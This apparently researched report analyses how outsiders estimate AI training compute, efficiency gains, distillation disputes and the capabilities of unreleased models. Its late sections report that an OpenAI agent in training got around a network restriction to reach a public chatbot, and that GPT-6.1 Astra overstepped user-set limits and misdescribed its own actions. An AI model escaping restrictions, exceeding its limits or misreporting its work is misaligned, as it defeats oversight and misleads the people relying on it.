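DeepSeek's later paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the missing numbers for the hardware formula. A cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. That leaves about 120,000 of the reported chip-hours for the later stages of training. Each chip achieved either 385 or 432 trillion operations per second, depending on how you count the arithmetic for *attention*, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. Over 2.67 million chip-hours, this comes to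 3.7 × 10²⁴ or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The two formulas give results within about 25% of each other, and most of the gap comes from attention, which the second formula leaves out. This agreement shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but they could still be false, because all of them come from DeepSeek.

The same figures show that utilisation is easy to misuse. DeepSeek reports 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, although it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Measured against Denain and Wu's 8-bit peak, utilisation was 25% to 29%. An analyst who multiplied the 8-bit peak by DeepSeek's percentage would overestimate the run's computation by about 50%.

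*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes an estimate that relies a little less on DeepSeek's disclosures. It replaces the reported token count with a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens. The estimate came to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below the reported hours. The calculation still used the model size and design that DeepSeek disclosed. The rule of thumb is also unreliable in general, because developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight.

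A harder test is to estimate the computation knowing only what chips DeepSeek had. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated that the company had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, as well as slower chips. With the same assumptions as in the worked example, the 20,000 faster chips would give between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle of that range is about ten times too high, and the bottom is about four times too high.

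The estimate was too high mainly because the observer had assumed the run used at least half of the 20,000 chips, when it used 2,048, about a tenth. Better knowledge of the network might not have helped, because DeepSeek had designed it for up to 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000 due to what its paper calls "policy and regulatory constraints".

### What the V3 figure left out

At two dollars per chip-hour, V3's reported training cost was about $5.6 million. Many people mistook this for the whole cost of developing the model, and in January 2025 the figure caused considerable alarm about how cheaply a Chinese company could match American ones. Patel and colleagues called the figure wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them,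 and pointed out that one of V3's key innovations had taken a team several months to develop.

DeepSeek had disclosed the omission, however. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that the company explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". Estimates of training compute usually exclude such work too, and Epoch AI advises analysts not to count trial runs.

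DeepSeek gave a rental price for one training run, while Patel and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole fleet of chips, which DeepSeek shares with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and which is also used for trading, research and inference. Their estimate doesn't contradict the reported 2.788 million chip-hours. If they are right about the fleet, its 10,000 H800s could have supplied those hours in under 12 days, leaving plenty of capacity for experiments. Neither claim is easy to verify, because DeepSeek's hours are self-reported and SemiAnalysis keeps much of its evidence for paying customers.

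### How much computing power goes to experiments

Like DeepSeek, OpenAI uses most of its computing for work other than its best-known training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated that 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

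The $5 billion is itself uncertain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, the share for final runs would be about 12%, so this assumption has little effect on the result.

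Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development computing at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. These figures are mixed evidence for the theory that companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's share fits the theory but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's would fall to about 12% without one video model.

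These are shares of money, and the shares of computation are probably higher. Experiments often fail or leave chips idle between jobs, while engineers work hard to keep chips busy during a final run. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of other research, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of spending. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which lowers utilisation. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s.

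Customers also use a large part of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research and development half, they used around 5% of the company's total, spread across several models.

An observer should therefore assume very different shares depending on what the chip count covers. Half to all is reasonable for a single cluster the developer built for a particular run. Epoch took this approach to GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of early 2025. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, along with another firm's estimate, and concluded that OpenAI had probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At a utilisation of 0.3 to 0.5, this implies 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.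 OpenAI has not published a figure to check this against.

A better starting point for a company's whole fleet over a year is 5% to 20%. The share is lower still for a country's total stock, because many owners never train a large model. Growth in a company's fleet is also a poor guide to the size of its training runs. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

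### Estimates for the largest models

No leading closed model released in 2026 seems to have a reliable public estimate of its training compute. The open model V4-Pro does have one, which makes it an exception among the year's prominent models. Epoch's 2026 work on chip users covers companies, not individual models.

The older estimates are rough. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts xAI's Grok 3 at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵. The Grok 3 figure is at least plausible for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Pilz and colleagues put the site's peak speed at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so at a utilisation of 0.4 the run would have needed the whole cluster for 58 days, or half of it for 116. For GPT-4, Epoch relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration. It classes the entry as "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends a factor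 of 31 either way. The rating reflects the least certain of the model's compute, size and data, so the compute estimate may be somewhat more certain than the rating suggests.

Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's database with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 in its central scenario, 10 in its slower one and 80 in its faster one. The projections are extrapolated from investment and past releases, and nobody can check them properly while developers keep their figures secret.

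Fleet estimates give a rough upper bound on the computation a run used. Epoch's median estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents. If OpenAI had used all of those chips for a single run lasting 100 days, at a utilisation of 0.4, the run would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 15 times the estimate for Grok 3. If final training runs instead took 5% of that fleet's computing over a year, they would total about 10²⁷ FLOP.

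## Why equal training compute gives unequal models

Two developers can each spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run and end up with very different models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to reach the same score.

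That spread is a factor of about 6.4 either way from the middle. In the worked example above, the observer's compute estimate was uncertain by a factor of only 2.4. An observer who learned the exact compute would therefore still have most of their uncertainty about the model.

### Better algorithms and data

A better algorithm reaches the same performance with fewer operations, or better performance with the same number. Under the formula 6 × N × D, doubling a model's weights and halving its training tokens leaves the compute unchanged but changes how well the model performs. Developers used to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and they got better models with the same compute once they corrected the balance.

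A model learns more per token from better data. Developers now filter web pages heavily and add *synthetic data*, which is text written by other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most efficiency gains may come from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, and the article leaves open whether better data can explain all of it.

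A cluster draws much the same power whether its software is good or bad, so payments for training data are a better clue to a model's quality than satellite images. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had annual revenue of over $1 billion, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related costs in the billions. An intelligence agency might find out that a rival was buying a lot of data but would struggle to tell how much the data improved the model.

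### Post-training and the example of GPT-5

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use post-training to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch estimates that this let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

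The saving would explain Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier GPT generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up that pattern.

GPT-5 was the better model, although an observer ranking the two by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so the gap was equal to roughly a year of progress.

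GPT-4.5's extra compute was still useful. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, to estimate how much a larger pretraining run should help. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as that trend predicted. But OpenAI had found a way to improve its next model with less compute. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and spare compute to apply the new post-training to a model of GPT-4.5's size.

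The comparison also favours GPT-5 in one respect, because its score comes from a setting that lets it reason for longer. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion. An observer who tracked the company's total compute might therefore have ranked the models correctly, although total compute is weak evidence about any particular model.

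Post-training is harder to detect than pretraining because reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers to an outside observer. A developer can also start from the weights of an open model, in which case there is no pretraining run to detect.

### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because the new model (the student) learns from answers that a stronger model (the teacher) has already produced. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute. Estimates of a student's training compute usually leave out the compute the teacher's developer used.

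Distilling a rival's model, which means training a new model on its outputs, leaves the clearest trace in the rival's usage records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as accounts that run around the clock without normal human pauses and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. American agencies have an unusual advantage because the companies holding these records are in their own country. They would have no such records if a Chinese developer distilled its own secret model or an open one that it had downloaded.

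On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

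American officials and developers had made similar accusations before. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. *В Китае отвергли обвинения в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-технологий* (Воробьева, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also accused several Chinese developers. The two companies can see who uses their models, so they are in a good position to know, but they also want protection from cheaper competitors.

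China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry did not specifically deny that the six companies had trained on American models' answers. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

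Both sides agree that distillation is a standard technique, and the US advisory calls it legitimate and useful. The scale of the alleged campaigns, the Chinese government's knowledge of them and their importance to the finished models are assertions. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complains in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory does name models, periods and skills, but readers have to trust the agencies about who was behind the accounts.

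Its claim that GPT-5 was among the models DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 is also hard to reconcile with the dates. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August. The agencies may have meant later versions, but they don't say so.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had received classified briefings and may have seen better evidence, but they also drew on the September advisory, so their conclusion isn't fully independent support for it.

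Even if the accusations are true, the distilled text would be a tiny part of the training data. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.03% of the 33 trillion used to train V4-Pro. They would hardly change the size of the run, but they could still matter a great deal in post-training, where a model learns a lot from a few good examples of reasoning.

Pure imitation tends to stop near the teacher's level, but a developer can distil first and then use reinforcement learning to improve the model further. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. That is a fair point about pure imitation, but it leaves out the further training.

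### More computation per answer, and better tools

A finished model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts at a problem and keeps the best. According to a comment on the December 2025 post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without on an index of ten benchmarks compiled by Artificial Analysis.

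This extra computation is small compared with training. At about two operations per active weight, V4-Pro needs roughly 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, or 10¹⁴ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A thousand attempts at one hard problem, each using 100,000 tokens of reasoning, would take 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 100,000 times as much as the short answer but only a millionth of the training run. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would take about 28 hours.

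An observer might notice a large cluster that answers hard questions all day, but in satellite images it would look much like one that answers millions of easy questions.

More computation per answer can't always make up for a weaker model. Making many attempts helps most when a correct one is easy to recognise, for example by running code. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one, comparing this to expecting enough first-year students to outdo a leading researcher.

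A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if it is given tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs its code, or software that stores notes during a long task. Test results can vary a lot depending on the note-storing software. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated in 2023 (cited by Epoch AI) that individual improvements made after pretraining usually helped as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. A small team can write such tools on laptops, so an outsider would probably need a source inside the company to learn about them.

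### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually combine these gains into one number, which is how many times less training compute is needed each year to reach a given level of performance. The estimates differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

The most cited figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

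Ho and colleagues got about 6 with their capability scale. They assumed that a model's score S depends on its training compute F in this way:

S = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family the same way but with different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

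The weak point is k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 but only 0.12 for Llama 3.1, a difference the researchers couldn't explain. A lower k means compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the progress, and the estimate based on Llama 3.1 alone is about 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

The highest of the main estimates is for catching up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. In the December 2025 post, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index and compared the first model to reach each score with later models that reached it using less compute. The median decline in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for single scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the method is very sensitive to a few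 models. He forecast a decline of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

V4-Pro gives a rough check on this estimate. If CAISI was right that V4-Pro was eight months behind the leading models in April 2026, it roughly matched those of August 2025, which were ahead of Grok 3. V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 40 times less than the estimated 4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 14 months earlier. This implies that the compute needed fell about 24-fold a year, but the comparison uses only one pair of models and Grok 3's figure is uncertain.

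| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |

Catching up is faster partly because followers know that a result is possible and can distil the model that achieved it. The catch-up estimate also includes gains from post-training, which the 2024 figure leaves out. It includes newer models' gains from reasoning longer too, although that moves some of the compute from training to use. Some developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on the tests.

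Poor data is a problem for all three. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems it examined, including every one from 2026. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. Its author's best guess is about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6.

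### What this does to a fixed ceiling

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because a run of that size is enough to give a model some dangerous ability. The table shows what it would take to train a model with the same ability three years later. It assumes a 100-day run on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, and draw the same power as in the earlier estimates.

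| Yearly factor | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 35 MW |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 4.4 MW |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.3 MW |
| 6 | 5 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.2 MW |
| 16 | 2 × 10²² | 7 | under 0.01 MW |

At a factor of 3, the ability would take about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 did. At a factor of 6, the chips would fit in a few racks, and a developer could hide them almost anywhere. The ceiling would still stop larger runs but no longer prevent anyone from acquiring the ability it was meant to block. A treaty could lower the ceiling every year, but the smaller runs would be harder to detect.

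The last row is probably too pessimistic. Catching up quickly depends on having stronger models to learn from, and a ceiling that everyone obeyed would limit those models. Some of the gains also appear only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage would be over 20,000-fold if the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, though that is far beyond the sizes the researchers tested.

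If that pattern holds, some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from larger training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point about past estimates, which come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Algorithmic progress under a compute ceiling might therefore be slower than the table suggests, especially if the treaty also limited the compute available for experiments.

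Models would still improve under a ceiling on training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that capabilities would rise by about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with constant training compute, compared with 0.55 for the leading models when compute was growing. At the central estimate, a ceiling would slow progress by a little under half, and two years of improvement would roughly equal the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

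### What large runs still buy

Leading developers keep paying for larger runs, which suggests they find them useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5-fold a year. If efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year, compute accounts for about half to 70% of the combined growth in compute and efficiency, measured in logarithms.

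Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models to training compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it. They find that clever methods matter most for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

The evidence for the frontier is weaker than it looks. The calculation puts GPT-4.5's training compute at nearly 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed around 4 × 10²⁷, about six times the highest figure implied by Epoch's chip estimates. A smaller figure for GPT-4.5 would reduce the share that compute explains. The data also end in March 2025, five months before GPT-5 was released.

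Still, a developer with much less compute than its rivals would have to make up for it with better methods every year, while the rivals improved theirs too. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay small for long. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, since the company keeps the figure secret.

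The gap between Chinese and American models fits the view that compute matters. Epoch's smuggling estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 1.74 million H100e, while ChinaTalk estimates that all of China had 2.8 million. If compute and efficiency together improve 10- to 30-fold a year, a developer with equal methods and a tenth of the compute would be 8 to 12 months behind. CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was eight months behind. The match is partly luck, because a country's total compute doesn't determine the size of its largest run.

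The gap also changes quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

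In some fields the gap may be smaller than the average. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that an American developer tested the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) in September and found it about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees don't name the developer, and they want tougher policies on Chinese models. But if the finding is right, a company in a country with a fraction of America's chips matched one of the most dangerous American AI capabilities in that time, and then let anyone download the model.

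## Judging a model without its weights

Anyone could download and test the Zhipu model that worried the House committees. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders have to judge the model from what the developer sells, what it publishes and what it fails to keep secret.

### Testing a model through its developer's service

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 but did not release its weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists its price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. An American agency with an ordinary customer account could run it on 1,000 long tasks, with a million output tokens for each, and pay $4,500 for the output.

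However, the agency would be testing a product, which may be weaker than the model behind it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that same month, and both are the same underlying model. Fable has more safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is open only to organisations Anthropic has verified and to some business customers. A foreign tester with access only to Fable would learn little about the model's ability to break into computer networks, because the safeguards would block many of the requests. Anthropic announced the less restricted version, but another developer could keep such a version secret.

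A tester can see when a model refuses a question, but it is harder to notice when a service passes a risky question to a weaker model or allows customers less reasoning time than the developer's own staff get. Customers also usually can't retrain the model to stop refusing, whereas someone with the weights could.

Some governments get better access by agreement. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and without the standard safeguards. The model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that others install) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that only bought access could not have repeated this test, and a developer is unlikely to offer a rival state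 the same access as AISI.

Developers can also change a service without telling anyone. If a model scores lower in June than in May, the cause could be new safeguards, a smaller reasoning budget or a different model under the old name. A tester who repeats the same questions every week will notice the change but may not be able to explain it. The developer may also detect the tester, because automated accounts that send thousands of hard questions look much like the distillation accounts that American companies already watch for. It could then close the account or give it worse answers.

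Nearly all of these problems make the model look weaker than it is. A high score shows that the model can do the task, unless it saw the answers in training, but a low score is only weak evidence that its owner can't get better results from it.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

When outsiders can't query a model, its published work may be the only direct evidence of its abilities. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, which came largely from a model it had neither released nor named. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others.

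Proofs are unusually good evidence because a reader can check them without trusting the author. Some of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version in late November. Experts have to check the others by hand, which is slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed notable to him, and only one had a Lean check.

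Even a Lean check covers only the statement in the code. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

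A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is more serious. OpenAI claimed on 26 October that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound, and left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists. When the committee released the Lean code, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof was of a weak kind that the official problem statement explicitly excludes. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but an expert still has to judge whether it proves what OpenAI claimed.

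A correct and important result shows that some system solved the problem once, with an unknown amount of effort and help. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would solve about 40 of them, enough for an impressive announcement. If each of the 372 families answered one problem, the success rate was about 9%, but families and problems may not match one to one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

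The manuscripts also don't reveal how much computation went into them. OpenAI said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. But more than 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to a report relayed by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*. That is about 13 million tokens per agent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's public price of $40 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $5.2 million.

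OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computation for each problem. Sutherland therefore told Scientific American that people should treat the single-agent claims as "unverified" until others can reproduce the results with the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

An impressive result doesn't prove that a secret model is far ahead of the public ones. OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra about a month before the model's release. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that an OpenAI researcher acknowledged failures and that public models later reproduced one of the ten results.

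An intelligence agency would care more about a model's skill in hacking or biology than in mathematics, but a developer has good reasons not to publish a model's best work in those two fields. Skill in mathematics is at most indirect evidence of skill in either.

### Developers' own reports

Developers can run tests that nobody else can, and some publish the results in safety reports, but they choose the tests, the conditions and which results to include. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured only about 10% the following April. Both figures may be right, because the released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have allowed more computation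 per answer. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, according to Fortune (2025). It had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally.

Almost everything the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from OpenAI. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it had cancelled the release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but was worse at staying within the limits users had set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* relays that it was also less reliable in describing what it had done. A foreign analyst could learn from this that the model existed and why OpenAI was holding it back, but not, for example, how much better it was than GPT-6 Astra at finding software flaws.

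An analyst could also easily have confused GPT-6.1 Astra with another secret model. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company said this agent was a different model. An analyst who assumed that OpenAI had only one unreleased model would have treated evidence about two models as evidence about one.

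### The gap between internal and public models

First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research questions that 11 mathematicians released in February 2026, allows a rare comparison between public models and one still in training on the same problems. Public models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up. OpenAI thought that a model it was still training had probably solved five or six, although mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of those proofs. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, human experts worked alongside OpenAI's model, so their help may explain some of the difference.

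Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how long a leading model can stay out of public view. Most Anthropic employees could use an early version from late February 2026, according to a chart by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Outsiders first heard of it in late March, when journalists reported on a draft announcement that the company had left in an unsecured data store. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave access only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities.

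In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton used the same chart to estimate that Anthropic's best internal model led its best public one by an average of about five points on a capability index between February and September. This is one reader's calculation for one company, and index points are hard to interpret.

Delays are easier to interpret. OpenAI says it began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August, and the agents finished the proof on 5 September. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026) reports that in early November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the model would be out soon. OpenAI had still not released it on 24 November, 11 weeks after announcing the proof.

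Eight days passed between the start of training and the proof, and OpenAI presumably started from weights it had already pretrained. That short gap should also worry anyone hoping for early warning from satellites.

Some people want to reduce the gap by law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build a stronger one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring the developer to release the model to the public during that time. Such a law would also help foreign observers, but it would reveal nothing about models in countries that didn't adopt it.

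### Unreleased Chinese models

The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and concludes that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The 2025 assessment made the same judgement about 2030, as BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* reported. These judgements concern China's standing and ambitions, so a reader can't learn from them what any unreleased Chinese model can do.

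Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have "limited visibility" into the models that China doesn't release, and that the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The usual estimates, from three months to CAISI's eight, are based on released Chinese models. To compare the best internal models, an analyst has to allow for what each side is holding back:

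internal gap = public gap + American internal lead − Chinese internal lead

A country's internal lead is how many months of progress its best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Suppose the best American public model is seven months of progress ahead of the best Chinese one, and American developers have an internal lead of three months. The gap between the two countries' best internal models is then ten months if Chinese developers hold nothing back, and four months if they hold back six months of progress.

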